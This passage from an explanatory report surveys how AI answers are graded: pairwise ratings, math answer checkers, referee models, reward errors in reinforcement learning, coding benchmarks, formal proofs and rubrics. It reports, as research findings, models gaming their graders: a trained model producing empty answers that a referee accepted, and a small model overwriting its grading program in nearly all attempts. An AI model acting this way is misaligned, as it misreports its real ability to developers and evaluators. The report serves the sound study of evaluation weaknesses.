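Training nearly doubled the 7B model's F1, and even the trained 3B model did better than GPT-4.1. But these figures do not show how often each referee errs on ordinary answers, because VerifierBench consists of disputed cases. Selecting these cases also put Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage, since it removed most of the answers they graded consistently. The general models also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

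On the hard part of VerifyBench, a similarly named test by another group, the 32B CompassVerifier was 89.7 per cent accurate and DeepSeek-V3 was 81.8 per cent accurate when both used a prompt by Liu and colleagues. With VerifyBench's own prompt, the figures were 86.8 and 78.6 per cent, so CompassVerifier kept its lead when the instructions were unfamiliar. Two other trained referees, xVerify and a model from Tencent, could not follow that prompt at all. A general model is usually easier to move to a new task, because the evaluator only has to rewrite its instructions.

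### From pairwise verdicts to ratings

The simplest way to rank models from pairwise verdicts is by win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins. If a tie counts as half a win, a model with 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 70 per cent. But a win rate depends on the opponents, so 70 per cent against a strong model means more than 70 per cent against a weak one.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, takes this into account by giving every competitor one number for its strength. On the scale of the Elo system, which chess players use, the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

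P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Solving for the rating difference gives 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)). For a win rate of 70 per cent, this is 400 × log₁₀(0.7 / 0.3) = 400 × 0.368, or about 147 points. A difference of 0 points corresponds to a win rate of 50 per cent, 100 points to 64 per cent, and 400 points to 91 per cent. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

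The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, A should be rated about 294 points above C and beat it 84 per cent of the time.

There are two common ways to estimate the ratings. Classic Elo changes a model's rating after every game by K × (result − predicted probability), where K is a constant that sets the step size. With K = 10, a model with a predicted win rate of 70 per cent gains 3 points for a win and loses 7 for a defeat. Recent games count more, which suits chess players because their strength changes. The Bradley-Terry method uses all the games at once to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the games does not matter.

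Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, began with classic Elo ratings. LMSYS, the research group behind it, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it changed to Bradley-Terry because it had the full history of votes, most models do not change, and the new ratings were more stable. At the time, GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 1217 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1112, a gap of 105 points, which means GPT-4 Turbo would be expected to win only 65 per cent of the time. The same calculation works when the verdicts come from a referee model instead of people.

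Ratings also need a margin of error. LMArena, the site's later operator, released the software *Arena-Rank*, which calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each rating. In its sample leaderboard, the interval is 1082 to 1114 for the second-placed model and 1078 to 1108 for the third. Because these intervals overlap so much, we cannot tell from the votes which of the two models is better.

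### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Bradley-Terry assumes that a single, fixed number can describe each model's strength. That assumption fails if a model changes without notice, which is why LMSYS began rating different versions of GPT-4 separately. It also fails if the verdicts form a cycle.

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry gives the three models the same rating and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. If the models are instead ranked by win rate against a fixed baseline, the choice of baseline decides which model comes first. The order is A, B, C when B is the baseline; B, C, A when C is; and C, A, B when A is.

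Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in referee verdicts on AlpacaEval's instructions. For each of four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4 to 8 per cent of the instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as referee, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from random verdicts, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three verdicts without ties are cycles. Adding a checklist to the prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles, while asking the referee to reason before its verdict increased it.

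Averaging over all the instructions removed the cycles among the 20 models in the study, but not every inconsistency. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. Small differences like this can change the order of closely matched models. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the baseline, only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank throughout.

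Their solution was to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. After a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.950 to 0.964, a small gain for ten times as many comparisons. They also tested a smaller tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. It needs about five pairings to place a model on a leaderboard of 20, and its rankings agreed with the human votes almost as well as the full tournament's.

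## When the right answer is known, which grader errs less?

Pairwise ratings are mainly for questions with no single right answer. When a question has an answer key, a rule-based grader and a referee model can mark the same answers, and researchers can count each one's errors. Most of these comparisons use mathematics or science. A good rule usually makes fewer errors than a small referee on short answers, while a strong referee makes fewer than the rule on complicated formulas. Asking a referee only about the answers a rule rejects often works better than using either alone.

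### How a checker marks a mathematical answer

A mathematical answer checker first extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the model was instructed to put around it. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the reference answer. The comparison can have several stages. One checker examined in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests for identical text, then compares the two answers as numbers with a small tolerance, and then uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal.

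Equivalent answers can fail this comparison because nobody can write rules for every way of expressing the same thing. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the key gives an angle as π/4, the model answers 45°, and the rule rejects it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that rejected −4in because the key had −4ni, with the imaginary unit i in upright type. It also rejected a correct infinite product whose index was m where the key used n.

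*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies the causes of false rejections on a large set of mathematics problems. The most common was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

Xin measured how much the choice of checker matters by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is certain to be an error. Four checker configurations accepted 53.8, 79.9, 87.3 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. The two lowest figures come from two settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify, which gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites. Papers rarely report which setting they used.

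The test probably exaggerates the differences that a benchmark would show. Xin wrote 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms, and without them the range narrows to between 57.5 and 88.3 per cent. Half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, for example by adding a full stop. These caused 93 per cent of the errors that Math-Verify made in its default setting, which rejected only about 3 per cent of the other rewrites. The effect on a benchmark score therefore depends on how often models end their answers with a stray full stop or line break, which Xin did not measure.

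Rules can also accept wrong answers. The three-stage checker allows a numerical answer to differ from the reference by one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin found that it accepted every answer that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more, and none if the reference was smaller. This tolerance suits measured quantities but is wrong for exact counts.

### Rules, a referee and a reward model on the same answers

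Tao and colleagues also ran a third checker, a referee and a reward model on the 750 answers they used to compare two checkers. The referee, general-verifier, is a small model trained to compare an answer with the answer key. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, scores how good each answer looks based only on the question and the answer, and the evaluator chooses a pass mark.

The published rates imply that about 52 per cent of the answers were correct. The last column shows the benchmark score each grader would have reported, calculated using that share.

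| Grader | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Score reported (true score 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule in the verl training software | 10.1 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Math-Verify, used directly | 38.6 | 1.6 | 21 |
| Math-Verify, as set up in verl | 68.4 | 0.0 | 35 |
| Referee (general-verifier) | 49.5 | 6.3 | 29 |
| Reward model, pass mark 1 | 91.7 | 46.4 | 70 |
| Reward model, pass mark 5 | 73.8 | 23.9 | 50 |
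| Reward model, pass mark 7 | 62.4 | 18.1 | 41 |

All three rules were too strict, and so was the referee, which rejected half of the correct answers. Only the reward model was lenient. With a pass mark of 5, it gave almost the true score even though it marked a quarter of the answers wrongly, because its false acceptances and false rejections happened to cancel.

The best rule erred on 16 per cent of the answers, compared with 29 per cent for the referee. But the other two rules erred on 32 and 46 per cent, so the choice of rule mattered more than the choice between a rule and a referee. The questions were also unusually hard for rules to grade, because half of the 250 were chosen for answers with complicated forms that tend to cause false rejections.

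A grader that is lenient on one set of answers may be strict on another. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by El Mansouri and colleagues in which the same reward model accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39 per cent of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may be easier to recognise than the mistakes models make on their own.

### Stronger models produce answers that are harder to check

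Huang and colleagues tested three rules on more ordinary questions. The simplest rule, which mainly compares text, wrongly rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average and 22 per cent on Skywork-OR1, a difficult set. The other two rules, which can interpret formulas, wrongly rejected 8 and 7 per cent on average, and 14 and 12 per cent on Skywork-OR1. All of the answers came from one strong open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

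GPT-4o supplied the labels, so when it mislabels an answer that the rules graded correctly, the error is counted against the rules. Its agreement with people was lower on Skywork-OR1 (a kappa of 0.91) than on the three other mathematics sets (0.94 to 0.96). Some of the apparent false rejections on Skywork-OR1 may therefore be labelling errors, but with agreement this high, there are probably few.

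Rules also missed more correct answers when the answering model was stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated. The missed answers can hide progress. For example, a weaker model that gets 70 per cent of the questions right and a stronger one that gets 74 per cent right will both score about 68 per cent if the rule recognises 97 per cent of the weaker model's correct answers and 92 per cent of the stronger model's.

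Referees without a reference answer seem to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers such a referee caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the answering model became stronger.

Outside mathematics, rules do much worse. On a set of general science questions, the three rules Huang and colleagues tested accepted 35, 58 and 47 per cent of the correct answers. Hugging Face's rule, the best for mathematics, was not the best for science.

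### Asking a referee only about rejected answers

Nearly every answer that a good rule accepts is correct, so a referee has little to add there. The rejected answers are a different matter. Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule had rejected and had two referee models mark them again. Both referees considered 38.5 per cent of these answers correct. When people checked 200 of those, they disagreed with only one. (This is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14 per cent, which is a share of the correct ones.)

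Huang and colleagues compared hybrid grading, the rule-then-referee method of *StudyBench*, with each grader alone. These are averages over their four mathematics sets, for answers by the same 32-billion-parameter model:

| Grader | Correct answers accepted (%) | Accepted answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone (Math-Verify) | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| Small general referee alone | 76.1 | 97.5 |
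| Rule, then small general referee | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| Trained referee alone (general-verifier) | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Rule, then trained referee | 98.8 | 99.1 |

The small general referee, with 1.5 billion parameters, rejected almost a quarter of the correct answers on its own. Huang and colleagues found that small models can overthink easy cases. The rule settles most of those cases, so using the rule and the referee together worked better than using either alone.

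General-verifier, the referee that missed half of the correct answers in Tao and colleagues' test, missed fewer than 3 per cent here. The two sets of questions differ far more than the graders in either table do, so a grader's error rate is hard to interpret without a description of the answers it marked.

The last column also overstates the referees' accuracy, because most of the accepted answers were easy ones that the rule had already passed. Among the answers that the rule rejected, the small general referee recognised only 49 per cent of the correct ones, and 32 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong, a figure that rose to 48 per cent on Skywork-OR1. By comparison, general-verifier recognised 86 per cent of the correct answers, and 10 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

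Hybrid grading cannot correct a rule's false acceptances, because the referee never receives answers the rule has accepted. If the rule accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, that answer still passes.

### Do stronger referees do better?

The least favourable figures for a referee come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a rule rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while their referee rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

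At these rates, the rule makes fewer errors whichever model is answering, but its score is not always closer to the true one. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the rule marks 8 answers wrongly and gives a score of 72. The referee marks 20 answers wrongly but gives a score of 74, which is closer to 80 because some of its errors cancel.

Stronger referees can do much better than this. Aggarwal and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 as a grader of answers such as matrices, sets, intervals and equations. They sampled 200 answers on which o3 and the rule-based Math-Verify disagreed, half accepted only by o3 and half only by Math-Verify. Two people judged each answer independently, and the 168 on which they agreed form Principia VerifyBench. Of these, o3 judged 158 correctly, or 94 per cent, and Math-Verify the other 10.

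The rule both rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. The people judged 93 of the 168 answers to be wrong, and either o3 or the rule had accepted each of them. Since o3 made only 10 errors, the rule must have accepted at least 83 of these. A rule that almost never accepts wrong short answers can therefore be unreliable with complicated ones. However, the researchers fixed the number of cases of each kind, so the sample does not show how often either error happens. It also leaves out any answer that both o3 and the rule misjudged.

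Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared referees on a broader range of subjects. (This is a different test from the VerifyBench on which CompassVerifier kept its lead.) Experts labelled 3,989 answers to university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. About 45 per cent of the answers were correct, which makes it possible to work out approximate false acceptance rates:

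- xVerify 8B, a referee trained for grading, accepted 85 per cent of correct answers and about 6 per cent of wrong ones.
- Qwen2.5 7B, a general model that had to give its verdict at once, accepted 94 per cent of correct answers and about 25 per cent of wrong ones.
- Qwen3 14B, a newer general model with room to reason first, accepted 94 per cent of correct answers and about 11 per cent of wrong ones.

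Qwen3 14B was right on 91 per cent of all the answers, slightly more than any of the trained referees. The larger Qwen3 32B was right on 85 per cent, so a bigger model is not always a better referee.

The output limit also affected how strictly Qwen2.5 7B graded. The model accepted 92 per cent of the correct mathematics answers with a limit of 8 tokens, but only 48 per cent with a limit of about 4,000. Its accuracy stayed at 78 per cent because it also accepted far fewer wrong answers, so the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the change.

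The referees in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. The results for o3 already suggest that 33.6 per cent is much too high an estimate of the false acceptance rate for a leading model at the end of 2026. Strong referees still make errors, and Valjakka and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 suggest that they can misread what their instructions count as correct.

### When the answer key is wrong

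Both kinds of grader depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a rule that works perfectly rejects the correct answer, and so does a referee model that follows the key as instructed. Comparing the two graders may not reveal the error, because they agree.

Gupta and Joshi give several estimates of how common such faults are. Zhu and Kang collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4 per cent were actually correct. In those cases, either the key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They also found errors in 62 per cent of a sample of questions whose answers are database queries. These figures come from training datasets. Benchmarks that people have checked carefully should have fewer errors, as SimpleQA's estimated error rate of 3 per cent suggests.

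A checker can also fail to read a correct reference answer. Xin cites a Hugging Face report that one evaluation program accepted only about 94 per cent of its reference answers when it compared each one with itself. On the remaining roughly 6 per cent of questions, a model could copy the reference answer exactly and still get no credit.

Some answer keys now come from models. Aggarwal and colleagues produced keys for a training set of 248,748 problems by having OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answer each problem eight times. An answer became the key if at least five attempts agreed. The same model judged which answers were equivalent, and its judgments were sometimes inconsistent. It could judge the first answer equal to the second and the second equal to the third, but the first different from the third. The researchers added a step to resolve such contradictions, but a mistake that the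 model makes in at least five attempts can still become the key.

### Why an accurate grader can fail as a training reward

Developers also use these graders to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers each question several times, the grader marks the answers, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The grader's errors therefore influence which answers it marks later.

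False rejections mostly waste effort. A common version of the method trains a model on the differences between its answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when all of them receive the same mark. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule found no correct answer to 50 per cent of the questions. According to referee models, the figure was only 35 per cent. The rule had rejected the model's correct answers to the other 15 per cent, many of which were hard questions from which the model had the most to learn.

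Random errors are also fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the marks on 40 per cent of the questions. The trained model still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the marks were right. In theory, random errors multiply the strength of the training signal by

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

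J would be 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the referee that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500. According to *Rate or Fate?*, an analysis by Rad, Filom and colleagues, a model learns more slowly as J falls, stops learning when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. More computing power may not make up for a low J. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the marks given to two small models, and the loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computation.

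The most damaging errors are false acceptances that the model can learn to cause. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a referee they made by training the small general referee from the hybrid test on about 20,000 more graded examples. The training improved its grading of the answers that the rule had rejected. It now accepted 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49, and 73 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68.

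They then used several graders to train Qwen2.5 7B. The first two columns show its average score on six mathematics benchmarks, each after training on a different set of problems. The third shows its score on a set of hard science questions after training on science. Each figure is the best result from its run.

| Grader during training | DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
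|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then the newly trained referee | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

General-verifier improved on the rule every time, and most on science, where the rule rejects more than half of the correct answers. The newly trained referee barely helped in the first run and hurt in the other two. On science, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. Before its extra training, the same small referee had raised the DeepscaleR result to 57.3.

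In the DeepscaleR run, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark a sample of the answers throughout training as a check. After about 450 steps, the newly trained referee's marks rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell. The model being trained had learned to produce answers with no content, which some referee models accept.

A test on a fixed set of answers can easily miss a weakness like this. Suppose a referee always accepts one kind of worthless answer, and a model initially produces it once in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 8,000 answers would probably contain one example or none, so the referee's measured accuracy would hardly change. But during training, the model receives a reward every time it produces such an answer, so these answers become more common until they replace real attempts.

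A successful training run does not prove that a grader is safe. The small general referee caused no trouble when it supplied the reward in training, but it often accepted worthless answers when Huang and colleagues tested it on them directly. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover the flaw. A 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, did well both in training and in the direct test. Its marks stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

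Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that developers cannot, in general, detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts using only what they observe during such training. They also need information about which answers are correct. GPT-4o's marks served that purpose in Huang and colleagues' experiments. From the referee's marks alone, the failed run would have looked like a sudden improvement.

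## How are programs, proofs and professional work graded?

There are many good ways to write a computer program, a proof or a piece of medical advice, so none of them has a short answer key. Graders check the work itself by running the program on tests, verifying each step of the proof, or going through a list of criteria. Many grading errors occur because the tests or criteria leave something out or include requirements that the task never mentioned.

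### Unit tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a function must find the median of a list, and two tests check that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and [5] gives 5. A function that sorts the list and returns the middle item passes both. It fails on [1, 2, 3, 4], where the median is 2.5, but neither test uses a list of even length.

The tests in HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark of 164 short Python problems, had many gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that expanded the tests 80-fold. This lowered models' pass@k scores, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, with the largest drops between 19.3 and 28.9 per cent. The project also found that 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

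Longer test suites also make mistakes, sometimes rejecting correct programs. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that an extended set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, uses tests that the projects' own developers wrote. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker tried to write patches (changes to the code) that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5 per cent with repeated attempts. The share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower, since most are not written to exploit gaps in the tests. Closing these gaps automatically is also difficult. When language models wrote extra tests, 61.9 per cent of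 the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

A model that can edit the tests may not need a gap in them to pass. In one training experiment in the survey, a small model learned to overwrite the program that graded it, and did so in 99.9 per cent of its attempts while solving only 1.2 per cent of the problems.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and by February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

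- In 35.5 per cent, the tests required one particular implementation. In one problem, they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. A correct solution with a different function name fails.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.
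- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, even if all 362 unaudited problems are sound. A model that can't guess the hidden requirements would struggle to score above about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that.

The problems come from public code that developers also use to train models, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. On problems like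 this, a higher score may mean only that a model saw more of the benchmark in training.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, with many of the same faults as the earlier benchmark. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of those passes, since human reviewers considered low test coverage the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks.

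### Passing the tests and being merged

Even good tests only check how code behaves. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest. *Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one didn't properly implement the main function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers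 had needed.

That sample was tiny, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. METR (2026) then recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches.

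METR treated this 68 per cent as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time therefore scores 50. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

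The study favoured the models by having maintainers ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a patch. It disadvantaged them by allowing only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found a valid patch among the failures for only one. If faulty tests are more common than that, as OpenAI's audit suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

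### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The grader combines several kinds of check:

- It runs ordinary unit tests. For some tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the submission, so that a different function name does not cause a false rejection.
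- It runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code has not detected the fault.
- It limits which files the agent may change and by how much.
- A referee model reviews matters such as readability and design.

In FrontierCode, some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a maintainer from merging the code. A submission that fails any blocker scores 0, and every other submission receives a weighted share of all the points. Suppose three of five submissions pass every blocker and earn 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the points. The pass rate is 60 per cent, but the average score is 48 per cent. FrontierCode scores are therefore not comparable with SWE-bench pass rates.

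One task is to write a function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is correct, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will move. The project's maintainer had made this fault disqualifying, so the submission scored 0. A different maintainer might have called it a matter of style. This kind of disagreement is probably common, since METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

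Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, covers 55 per cent more projects and has 43 per cent more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, a task may describe a fault in one part of the code when the same fault exists in a similar part, and the agent has to find and fix both. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (points) |
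|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

Among the eight models Cognition compared, the gap between first and last place grew from 11 points to 28. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.83, and most of the difference in rankings comes from SWE-2, which fell from third to sixth.

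Lu and colleagues report that, in Cognition's own analysis, the first version made 81 per cent fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. The company keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to audit the tests as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest rule-based grader. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Unlike a unit test, which covers only the inputs someone chose, a formal proof covers every case to which the theorem applies.

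The checker can also handle proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

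People still need to read the statement of the theorem, which is short. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. It says that wherever this function is zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2. If the formal version didn't exclude the known zeros, it would be false and nobody could prove it. A statement that covers too few zeros is more dangerous. If it covered only zeros whose real part is greater than 1, the kernel would accept a short proof that has nothing to do with the real problem, because mathematicians have long known that there are no such zeros. Readers also have to check that the definition of the zeta function is right and that the proof does not assume any extra axioms.

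Such mistakes are common in benchmarks of formal problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five such benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were trivially true, which raises scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. The risk is greater when a model translates ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them. In one such system, 84.5 per cent of the accepted answers were correct, so about one in six was wrong despite having a valid proof.

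### Grading with a rubric

Evaluators often grade work such as legal memos and medical advice with a rubric, because software can't execute it or verify it step by step. A referee model decides whether the response meets each criterion. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) study how to write rubrics automatically. They give each criterion a weight of 5 (critical), 3 (major) or 1 (minor). The score is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

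One example comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A user writes that a friend who ate peanuts has a swollen throat, is struggling to breathe and is turning pale, and asks whether to "just take over the counter meds or what". Gemini 2.5 Flash replies that this is an emergency and tells the user to call an ambulance, help the friend use an EpiPen (an adrenaline injector) if they have one, loosen tight clothing, give no food or drink, and monitor the friend's breathing and consciousness. Below is how the reply does on six criteria, which are shortened from a rubric that a model wrote and have illustrative weights.

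| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services immediately | 5 | Yes |
| Advises using an adrenaline injector at once if there is one | 5 | Yes |
| Says to inject into the outer thigh, and that this works through clothing | 3 | No |
| Says how the friend should sit or lie | 3 | No |
| Says to monitor breathing and be prepared to start CPR | 3 | No |
| Advises against food and drink | 1 | Yes |

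The reply earns 11 of the 20 points, a score of 0.55. The fifth criterion could be judged either way, because the reply mentions monitoring but not CPR. A referee that counted it as met would raise the score to 0.70. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that each criterion test only one requirement, which would avoid this problem.

### Wrong verdicts on a criterion

Tkachenko and colleagues measured how often referees misjudge a criterion using ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics. Experts had already marked more than 3,400 pairs, each a response and one criterion. Four referee models marked the same pairs. GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.581, and the other three scored between 0.556 and 0.580.

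These are moderate levels of agreement, but people without expert knowledge did worse. On a subset of 367 criteria, their kappa with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini. They gave the same verdict as the experts 64 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 mini did so 72.5 per cent of the time. The study does not report how often two experts would agree with each other, so it is hard to tell how many of the disagreements are GPT-5 mini's mistakes and how many are on questions where experts differ.

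Running the referee, GPT-5 mini, again would correct few of its mistakes, because its verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2 per cent of the criteria.

Referees also differ in how strict they are. Tkachenko and colleagues trained two versions of a small model and had three referees score the same responses using the physicians' rubrics:

| Referee | Version trained with Rubricon | Version trained with a rival method |
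|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.739 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.675 | 0.648 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.536 |

All three referees scored the same version higher, by about 0.03, but changing the referee moved the scores by up to 0.17. Rubric scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same referee.

### Rubrics that omit what matters

A referee can judge every criterion correctly and still give a misleading score if the rubric is poor. The model's first rubric for the peanut question included several prohibitions, such as one against saying the situation is safe to manage at home. A reply that refused to help would meet all of them. Rubricon removes criteria that weak or evasive replies can satisfy, and adds criteria for requirements that the draft missed.

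To test a rubric, Tkachenko and colleagues had the same referee score responses by eight models twice, once with the generated rubric and once with one that experts wrote, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. For the peanut question, the correlation was 0.61 with the rubric's first draft, 0.42 after the additions and 0.93 after the removals. The responses and the referee stayed the same, so these changes came mainly from the rubric.

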